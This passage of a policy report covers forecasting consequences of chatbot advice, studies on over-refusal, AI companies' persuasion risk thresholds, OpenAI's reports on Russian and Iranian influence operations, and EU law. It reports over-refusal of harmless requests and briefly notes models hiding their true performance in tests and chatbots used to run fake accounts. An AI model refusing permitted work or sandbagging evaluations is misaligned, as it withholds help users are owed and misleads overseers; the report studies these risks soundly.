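Each label gives the likelihood of an event if the earlier events in the chain have already happened. If every step in a five-step chain has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance that the whole chain happens is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The last event might still be labeled "high", and a reader could easily mistake that for the chance that the advice leads to it.

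Small mistakes at each step also add up.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% |

If a model assigns a 90% probability to each step in a five-step chain of events when the true figure is 70%, it will overstate the probability of the final outcome by a factor of about 3.5. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't model the uncertainty in these chains, and that good estimates of the probabilities would be hard to get.

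A long chain can still point to a real danger, because many chains may lead to the same harm. If ten independent chains each have a 17% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 84%. If all ten depend on the same first step, which has a 70% chance, that falls to about 66%, and adding more chains that share the step could never raise it above 70%. So "this notice could damage trust in the town" may be a much safer prediction than any particular account of how the damage would happen. But the system would need numbers, and some idea of which chains overlap, to distinguish a well-supported warning from one that rests on a single guess repeated in different forms.

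The system would also need a second tree for the case where the chatbot wrote something else, because residents might lose trust in the town after finding lead in the water, whatever the notice said.

### Tests against real events

In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict how real social events unfold. They built timelines of five events from news and social media: a harassment dispute at a Chinese university library, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the US ruling on TikTok, a crisis at the computer company Super Micro, and President Trump's tariffs. They cut each timeline at 25 dates and asked models what would happen next and when.

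They took much more care than Sun's team to hide the events. They replaced every name, shifted all the dates in a timeline by the same amount, and had three other models try to identify the real event. They rejected any event that a model could name with high confidence. Restoring the real names and dates improved scores on the probability questions by only 1 point on average, so memory seems to have helped little.

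The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 75.0 out of 100 overall, where answering 50% to every probability question scores 50. The other five scored between 63.4 and 70.6. On the probability questions, the score is 100 minus the average gap between the forecast and the outcome, so 75 doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 was right 75% of the time. This scoring can also penalise honest doubt. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to each of a set of events, three quarters of which happen, is perfectly calibrated but scores 62.5, while one who claims to be certain that every event would happen scores 75. Wang and colleagues found the same order of models under rules that reward honest probabilities, but a developer deciding how seriously to take a warning should still use those rules.

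Two of the results bear on event trees. First, models tended to expect whatever was currently in the news to continue, and a projector that keeps extending one story could make the same mistake. Second, adding step-by-step planning, a debate between agents, or a simulated population did not improve a model's overall score. The second result comes from only one base model, but it is a reason to doubt that arranging a model's guesses in a tree makes them more accurate.

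*SocietyBench* covers at most 90 days ahead, while the trees can extend for years. It also includes only events that became big enough to follow for weeks. Most advice leads to nothing newsworthy, and a projector has to predict that too.

The newest forecasting systems are very good at ordinary questions. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

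There is some dispute about how close models are to human forecasters. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the human results date from 2024 and that many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. In the latest contest, ten professionals beat the ten best bots, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

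Consequence trees require a different kind of forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones (if X happens, how likely is Y?) and causal ones (does X make Y more likely?). About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Causal questions are harder still. For example, if towns that publish reassuring notices lose public trust more often than other towns, the cause may be worse water rather than the notices.

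Alexander knew of no studies of how well AI systems make causal forecasts about the world. The institute plans to study such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Some evidence from simpler settings is encouraging. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites a Nature paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues; according to its title, language models can predict the results of social science experiments. Many such experiments measure one effect soon after one treatment, so success there would be better evidence that a model can predict the immediate effects of its advice than effects several steps later.

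*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) tests predictions of how beliefs change after a major event, which is closer to a single step in a chain of consequences. It compares the predictions with more than 12,000 data points from the betting markets Kalshi and Polymarket. But market prices reflect what traders believe will happen, and none of these tests begins with a chatbot's advice.

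### Acting on a warning of unknown accuracy

A developer can use a warning without knowing exactly how accurate it is, if responding to it has little downside. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the harm, multiplied by the damage that acting would prevent, outweighs the downsides of acting. Adding the date of the second water test to the notice takes almost no effort, so a 2% chance of preventing a loss of trust could justify it. Refusing to write the notice would leave the rumour unanswered, so it would require a far more reliable warning.

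It also makes sense to ask a model several times to foresee the consequences of its answer, because one run without a warning is weak evidence that the answer is safe. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models*, tested whether 36 models noticed risks that nobody had asked about. Even top models missed 45% to 55% of risks in repeated trials, mainly because their reasoning was unstable, not because they lacked knowledge.

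Warnings could also make a model more cautious about everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured how well 13 models distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones, and how readily they refused, under different standing instructions. All 13 refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing dangerous requests than when told to prioritise direct answers. The instructions had much smaller and less consistent effects on how well the models distinguished the requests.

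The study's averages give a rough idea of the tradeoff. Suppose a model distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones equally well under both instructions, at about the level typical in the study. Moving from the "answer" to the "refuse" instruction would raise its refusals of dangerous requests from about 73% to 81%, and its refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. If it received 10,000 requests that look sensitive, of which 100 were really dangerous, it would refuse about 8 more dangerous requests and about 275 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if the dangerous requests were for instructions to make a weapon, but hardly if they were questions about tap water.

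Considering consequences doesn't reliably keep a model from refusing harmless requests. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on harmless requests that contain alarming words, like asking how to "kill" a computer process. Qwen2.5-7B answered 65.6% of them normally, 50.0% when prompted to weigh consequences, and 45.7% with a plain safety prompt. Training it on examples of reasoning about consequences raised the share to 70.6%, but similar training lowered another model's share from 70.7% to 67.9%.

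Too much caution in public information can also spread misinformation. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the water, residents may get their answer from the people who started the rumour. If the notice has too many warnings, they may take it as confirmation that the rumour is true. A projector could predict these harms, but only if the developer also asks it to build a tree for the cautious answer.

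To measure how accurate the warnings are, a developer could have the projector give a probability and a date for each predicted event, then check the predictions whose outcomes become public. It could also randomly give users the original or the revised answer and ask them some weeks later what they did and what happened. Because serious harms are rare, this experiment would need a great many users, and it would miss harm to people who never used the chatbot, such as the parent who only read the notice.

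## How AI companies decide whether persuasion and propaganda are serious risks

When an AI company decides whether to release a model, no one yet knows how it will affect society. The largest developers base this decision partly on a safety framework, a document in which the company promises to test for certain dangers and act on the results. OpenAI adopted a framework in December 2023 that included persuasion among these dangers, then removed persuasion in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a similar risk to its own framework.

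### From a test result to a decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a decision takes five steps.

1. OpenAI chooses which abilities to track because they could cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.
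2. For each ability, it sets two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger.
3. Before a release, it runs automated tests with score levels fixed in advance, and sometimes adds slower tests with outside experts.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges from the results whether the model has crossed a threshold.
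5. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them even during development.

Top management can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

A threshold can delay a valuable product. In August 2026, OpenAI found signs that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra and began monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing required. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. A persuasion test could not have delayed Astra in this way, because OpenAI no longer has a threshold for persuasion.

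OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, but it still used the April 2025 version to classify Astra. There is some doubt about who applies the framework, because the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, though OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### How OpenAI rated GPT-4o

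In the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and rated each from low to critical. A model rated medium for persuasion was about as persuasive as typical human writing, and one rated high was more persuasive than almost all of it. A model rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower.

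OpenAI published its risk ratings for GPT-4o in August 2024. To rate persuasion, it measured how much the model's articles and chatbot conversations changed people's opinions on political topics, compared with human-written material. The model's material was not more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in 3 of 12 comparisons. OpenAI therefore rated the persuasion risk from the model's text as medium, only just above low.

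OpenAI tested how persuasive the voice version of its model was on more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. The AI's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the AI's effects had almost disappeared. OpenAI rated the voice version as low risk for persuasion.

Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o was rated above low, so it determined the model's overall rating of medium. But OpenAI could release a model rated medium without doing anything more, so the rating did not change its decision to release GPT-4o. The public rating gave outsiders a measurement they could compare with those of later models. OpenAI later tested its models on arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. By early 2025, its best models ranked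 between the 80th and 90th percentiles of human writers there.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI gave two reasons in April 2025: persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria, which concern severe harm, and many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which rules out manipulating political views, and its usage policies, which ban political campaigning and lobbying. It would also keep investigating influence operations, and it supported technical standards and state laws for recording where AI content came from.

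OpenAI did not explain how persuasion fares on each of the five criteria, but some are much harder to meet than others.

- The harm must be plausible. It is easy to describe a way for a persuasive chatbot to do serious damage, for instance by talking people out of a vaccine during an epidemic.
- A test must be able to measure an ability that closely tracks the severe harm. Survey experiments measure persuasion well, but the eight-week experiment showed that a score from one setting can be a poor guide to another.
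- The harm must be severe by OpenAI's definition. Losing an election to propaganda would not count unless it led to mass casualties or enormous economic damage.
- The harm must be new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Propaganda is old, but a skilled debater for every voter was not available in 2021.
- The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual changes in opinion usually fail this test.

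The last criterion can exclude a harm large enough to qualify as severe. In a made-up example, a chatbot with 200 million users convinces 1% of them to stop taking a medicine, which raises their risk of dying that year by 1 in 1,000 and causes 2,000 deaths. The case for tracking the chatbot's ability to persuade would be strong if the deaths all happened on one day, but spread over a year they might not show up in national statistics, and the company could argue that it had time to correct the chatbot. The criterion is a reasonable way to choose which dangers justify stopping a release, but it leaves out most of the slow effects on society that are hardest to detect by other means.

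OpenAI did not keep persuasion even as a research category, the group for abilities that don't meet the criteria but could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI has promised to develop better tests for the five abilities in this group, which include a model's ability to hide its true performance in tests. Persuasion now appears only indirectly, in the research category for carrying out a long attack without human direction, which includes tricking people where necessary.

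Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe saw the update as a change of approach that left persuasion to society and regulators or to OpenAI's other policies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, approved of the update overall but complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. His complaint is also relevant to persuasion, though he did not make it about that, because further training can make a model much more persuasive and tests of the original model would miss the change.

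The removal may have affected what OpenAI could release in 2026. That year, chatbots persuaded people more effectively than elite debaters, which suggests that the best models had reached or come close to "high" on the 2023 scale. A high rating would have required OpenAI to add safeguards that lowered it to medium, such as training the models to refuse requests for political persuasion. The comparison is inexact because the old scale referred to written content, while the chatbots' advantage depended on the length and speed of their replies. Still, OpenAI would at least have had to publish a rating and defend it.

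In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how parts of its approach comply with new laws, including European rules (covered in the next section). OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of that approach. The new document lists harmful manipulation, the use of a model to change beliefs or behaviour on a large scale by illegitimate means, as one of four systemic risks. It sets three tiers of danger for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

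Being at an early stage doesn't fully explain the missing tiers, because OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control even though it also calls most of those exploratory. Without a tier, OpenAI cannot apply its usual precaution of treating a model as having crossed a threshold if tests can't rule that out.

### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic chose

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. The company must then show, in a review before release, that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google, like OpenAI, described this part of its work as exploratory.

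This threshold is harder to reach than "high" on OpenAI's old scale. A chatbot could beat every human debater on the minimum wage without causing severe harm. It is also harder to test, because an experimenter can measure a change of opinion but has to estimate the harm that would follow, so two careful reviewers could easily interpret the same result differently.

Google DeepMind has run large experiments to help it judge these risks. In a study published in March 2026, it tested a model on about 10,000 people in the United States, the UK and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The researchers counted how often the model used manipulative tactics and measured whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. The model could manipulate people when told to, but using more manipulative tactics did not reliably make it more successful, and the results differed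 between topics and countries. A company that only searched transcripts for manipulative language could therefore misjudge the danger, and one that tested only financial advice would learn little about manipulation in conversations about health.

Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion in its October 2024 safety policy. It acknowledged the risk but thought researchers did not yet understand persuasion well enough for the company to make commitments about it. Anthropic has published persuasion research, and its usage policy bans influence operations. In April 2025 it reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for several clients. Claude wrote the posts and decided when each account should like, share or comment on other users' posts.

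### What OpenAI found in October 2026

A company that relies on its usage policy has to find the people who break it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups that the company removed from ChatGPT, one in Russia and one in Iran.

The Russian group ran a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman named Mia Clark. The center claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. It hired researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the center published more than 60 articles. Much of this was original work by the staff. The group's wider aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region and influence politics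 in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

The operation's most successful trick began with an email to schools. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Polish report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

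The group also spread fake audio. During protests in Bolivia in May, it circulated a recording in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

The Iranian group invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 articles, counting republished ones, appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. NBC News traced at least 21 of the articles to the Middle East Monitor, a British site. Others appeared in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can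 post without an editor's review.

OpenAI rated both operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures, from 1 to 6, how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. The table gives the ratings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

| | Main use of ChatGPT | Reach that OpenAI found | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
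| Russian operation | Reports to superiors, with some fake documents and audio scripts | Press stories, fact-checks, official denials and a politician's response | 5 |
| Iranian articles | Polishing articles and writing pitches to editors | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Iranian comments | Writing batches of social media comments | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |

Most earlier operations had rated 1 or 2, and none had reached 5. One of the least successful was a Chinese campaign rated 1. OpenAI reported that most of its posts got little or no response and that its false claims never spread beyond X.

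### How much the AI contributed

OpenAI's scale rates the operation, not the model's part in it. The Russian operation got the highest rating OpenAI has given, yet its operators used ChatGPT mainly for office work. They could have caused something like the Bandera affair back in 2016 with a fake email and a few press stories. OpenAI itself said that both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, with some tasks made easier.

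The Iranian articles are better evidence that AI helped, though not by increasing the volume. Nearly 100 articles in about 15 months is six or seven a month, which one hard-working freelancer could write. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the language authentic enough for real outlets to publish, and that such a group would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. That supports the 2023 prediction by Goldstein and colleagues that messages would become more credible. To test it properly, someone would have to send editors similar pitches written with and without AI and count how many of each were accepted.

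Both groups reached people mainly through outlets that already had readers. OpenAI says that, among the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Its investigator Ben Nimmo made a similar point to reporters in 2024, saying that AI could increase volume and improve translation but did not solve the main problem, which was distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). Every scam and influence operation in OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), used AI content, but their results differed greatly. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that propagandists have more trouble finding audiences than producing text.

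Refusals have limited effect on influence operations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. A safety test would record the refusal as a success, even though the operations had other people and tools to rely on.

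### What a company cannot see

A company sees only what people do on its own service. In July 2026, according to Lautman, the research group INPACT found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI found signs that the Mia Clark operators might be connected to Politology but could not confirm it. If a group plans a campaign with one company's chatbot and writes the posts with another's, each company sees only part of the operation. If the group runs an open model on its own computers, no AI company can see how it uses the model.

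The operations that companies find may also be unusual. Linvill thinks the Russian operators' use of ChatGPT for their own reports helped get them caught. More careful operators would have left fewer traces, so the 30 known cases are probably a poor guide to how common such operations are.

Those internal reports are also suspect. The Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to please their superiors. Lautman cites a false story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs, which earlier investigations had linked to Politology. OpenAI therefore looked for outside evidence, such as the published articles, and this is one of the best features of its report.

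Companies also choose what to publish. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scammers and hackers, but outsiders don't know how many others it found and didn't report. No company has much reason to publicise an operation that its safeguards missed for a year. Some of what OpenAI publishes also matches its interests. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese network campaigning against new data centres in the United States, which OpenAI needs for its business. The Chinese campaign rated 1 had targeted OpenAI itself, with false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Even if both reports are accurate, they could give readers a distorted idea of what propagandists usually care about.

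Finally, none of this evidence measures belief. An official denial shows that a claim worried a government, and a politician's response shows that the claim was useful to that politician. The denial in Bolivia may have reached more people than the fake recording did, in which case it could have corrected the falsehood or spread it further. To measure belief, someone would have had to survey residents of La Paz before and after the recording spread, and ideally also residents of a comparison city it never reached.

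### Thresholds or usage policy

OpenAI has a fairly strong case for relying on usage policy against propagandists. A release threshold works best when a single ability makes a model dangerous, such as enabling a novice to make a biological weapon. Persuasion has no obvious point at which it becomes dangerous, and the same ability helps a doctor convince a patient to take medicine. Withholding a persuasive model would also do little to stop the Iranian group, which needed only decent English. Banning the group's accounts dealt directly with the misuse, but only after the group had published articles for 15 months.

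Critics can reply that a company has little reason to keep testing for something it doesn't track. OpenAI released o3, its first model under the new framework, in April 2025, and the framework has not required a persuasion rating for any model since. Researchers outside the company have done some of this testing, but they usually get a model only after its release. OpenAI can also easily change the rules that replaced the threshold. It had revised its Model Spec again by November 2026, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

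Usage policy has a more serious gap, because it covers what users do to other people but barely addresses the chatbot's own effects on its users. The persuasion experiments suggest that a model can become more persuasive as a side effect of training and make more false claims as it does. If that happened, nobody would have broken a rule, and an investigator looking for suspicious accounts would find none.

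A company could measure how persuasive and accurate each major model is before release, and publish the results, without setting a threshold that would stop the release. The cost would be modest, since Velez and colleagues needed fewer than 2,000 people to measure the effect of an open conversation to within about 15%. If a new model proved twice as persuasive as the last one, the company could monitor the model's political conversations more closely, and regulators would have some warning. OpenAI could do this by making persuasion a research category, without accepting that it belongs alongside risks such as biological weapons.

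Such a test would still depend on the company's honesty. A company that wanted to slant its chatbot's political answers could pass the test with one version and release another. It would also control the usage policy and the logs.

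## European law that requires companies to assess risks to society

The European Union has two laws that require some companies to assess and reduce the risks their products pose to society. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services such as social networks and search engines. The AI Act covers AI models and products built with them. Under both laws, the company makes the first assessment itself, but a regulator can demand the evidence behind it and fine the company if its work is inadequate.

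### The Digital Services Act

The strictest part of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates the services that qualify. Its designations of August 2026 brought the total to 28, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A designated company must take four steps at least once a year.

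1. Under Article 34, it assesses the systemic risks that come from the design, working and use of its service. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public security, public health and children. It must also make an assessment before launching any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks.
2. Under Article 35, it takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it found. It might change how it ranks posts, for example, or label fake videos.
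3. Under Article 37, it pays an outside auditor to check whether it has met its obligations.
4. Under Article 42, it publishes the assessment and the audit, though it can leave out confidential information.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

Most misinformation is legal in the EU, and the DSA doesn't change that, so a platform can usually leave a false post online. But if its ranking system shows false posts about voting to millions of people, the company has to assess the risk this poses to elections and respond to it.

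Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request a company's internal data to study systemic risks or test whether its countermeasures are adequate. A wider group, including researchers at non-profit organisations, can use data that is publicly accessible on the service. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes how AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, a risk to media pluralism that Article 34 covers.

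### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, which ChatGPT can do. In the six months to 31 March 2026, 159.1 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation (Creatives Unite, 2026, *Commission*).

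OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The public will wait longer to read its first assessment, because companies can delay publication until after the audit. A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe, so it must also assess its advertising system and publish a searchable record of its ads.

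ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and it is unclear whether the DSA's duties cover those answers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages, so it might also treat ChatGPT's search and chat functions differently. But Article 34 covers a service's "related systems", and they think there is a case for including the chat function. Even if the chat function is excluded, they expect the risk assessment to cover the underlying model, because the model's training affects how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources.

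The distinction would make little sense to users, who can ask the same question twice and get the same false answer, once from a web page and once from what the model learned in training.

The right to publicly accessible data may also be less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network. Posts on a social network are often public, but conversations with ChatGPT are private unless somebody shares them. Researchers will mostly need vetted access to find out what the chatbot actually tells people about elections. OpenAI will have to find a way to provide conversations without exposing the people who wrote them.

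In August 2026, no other chatbot had its own designation, but a chatbot that is part of a designated service can fall under that service's duties. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over its chatbot Grok after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Because X was already a designated platform, the Commission didn't have to decide what kind of service Grok was.

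### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers whose general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, pose a systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a risk that meets three conditions.

- It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. High-impact capabilities are ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
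- It must have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from how many people the model reaches, or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or "the society as a whole".
- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model to the products that companies build on it.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chairs who oversaw the drafting of the Code of Practice, which sets out detailed rules for complying with the Act, assumed in a statement that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic risk duties.

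Article 55 requires those companies to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and hacking.

The first condition in the definition makes it harder to apply the Act to misinformation. Weak models usually make more simple factual errors than strong ones, so a developer can argue that these errors are not specific to advanced capabilities. The ability to persuade millions of people in conversation fits the definition much better.

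### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice turns Article 55 into steps that a company can follow. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies two ways to identify systemic risks. The first is a list of four risks that every company must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

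The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model makes possible the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do. The targets are either very large groups or people who make high-stakes decisions, and the abilities involved are persuading, deceiving and tailoring messages to particular people. The definition includes models that significantly improve these abilities, "particularly through multi-turn interactions" and where people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence". It says these abilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights".

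The word "strategic" seems to exclude a chatbot that misleads people by accident. The attention to hidden influence is also debatable. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, so a company that tested only for hidden influence would miss the stronger effect. People can resist an argument more easily once they know its purpose, though, which is a reason to treat secrecy as worse.

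The second way covers other risks to society. Under Measure 2.1, a company starts by "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". The list draws on risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to democratic processes, freedom of information and public mental health, and risks from false content. The company must also consider what it has learned from incidents and from monitoring the model after release. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which risks are systemic.

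The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes a model's tendency "to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information", as well as the number of people who use it. A company therefore has to consider accidental misinformation when it draws up its own list of risks. It can then drop the risk if it decides that the legal definition doesn't apply.

For every risk that remains, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates the danger and decides whether it is acceptable. Before putting the model on the market, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial guide by one of the drafters, lists ten commitments in the safety chapter. The last includes publishing summaries of the company's safety framework and model reports, but only "as necessary", so outsiders may see much less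 than the regulator does.

The Code also requires companies to estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier of danger their models have reached. OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, as the previous section described, so it has no basis for such an estimate. A taskforce of companies that signed the Code discussed both forecasting and scenarios of harmful manipulation at its third meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

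Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", as TechInformed reported. Meta refused to sign and said that the Code restricts innovation, according to Euronews (2025). No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories.

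### Enforcement and delays

Developers have had to comply with Article 55 since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

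The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as a "first tool of choice" for the AI Office, with formal powers reserved for cases where these talks are not enough. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

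The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These were sensible priorities after a summer in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers. But a small office dealing with urgent incidents will have little time to examine how a company assessed slow changes in public opinion.

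The AI Omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026, but not the duties on general-purpose models. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Stand-alone systems include those intended to influence an election or how people vote, so the rules for these systems will apply 16 months later than planned.

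Other rules against deception are already in force. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have had to carry a label, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Act has also banned harmful manipulation by AI systems since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. This ban covers particular systems and uses, whereas the Code's duty on harmful manipulation covers what a model makes possible.

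### A false answer about voting

An imagined case shows how the two laws fit together. In the week before a national election, a voter asks a chatbot where to vote. The chatbot replies that citizens can use any polling station, but in this country each voter is assigned to one. The voter goes to the wrong station just before it closes and cannot vote.

The duties depend on how the false claim reached the voter.

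| How the claim reaches the voter | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
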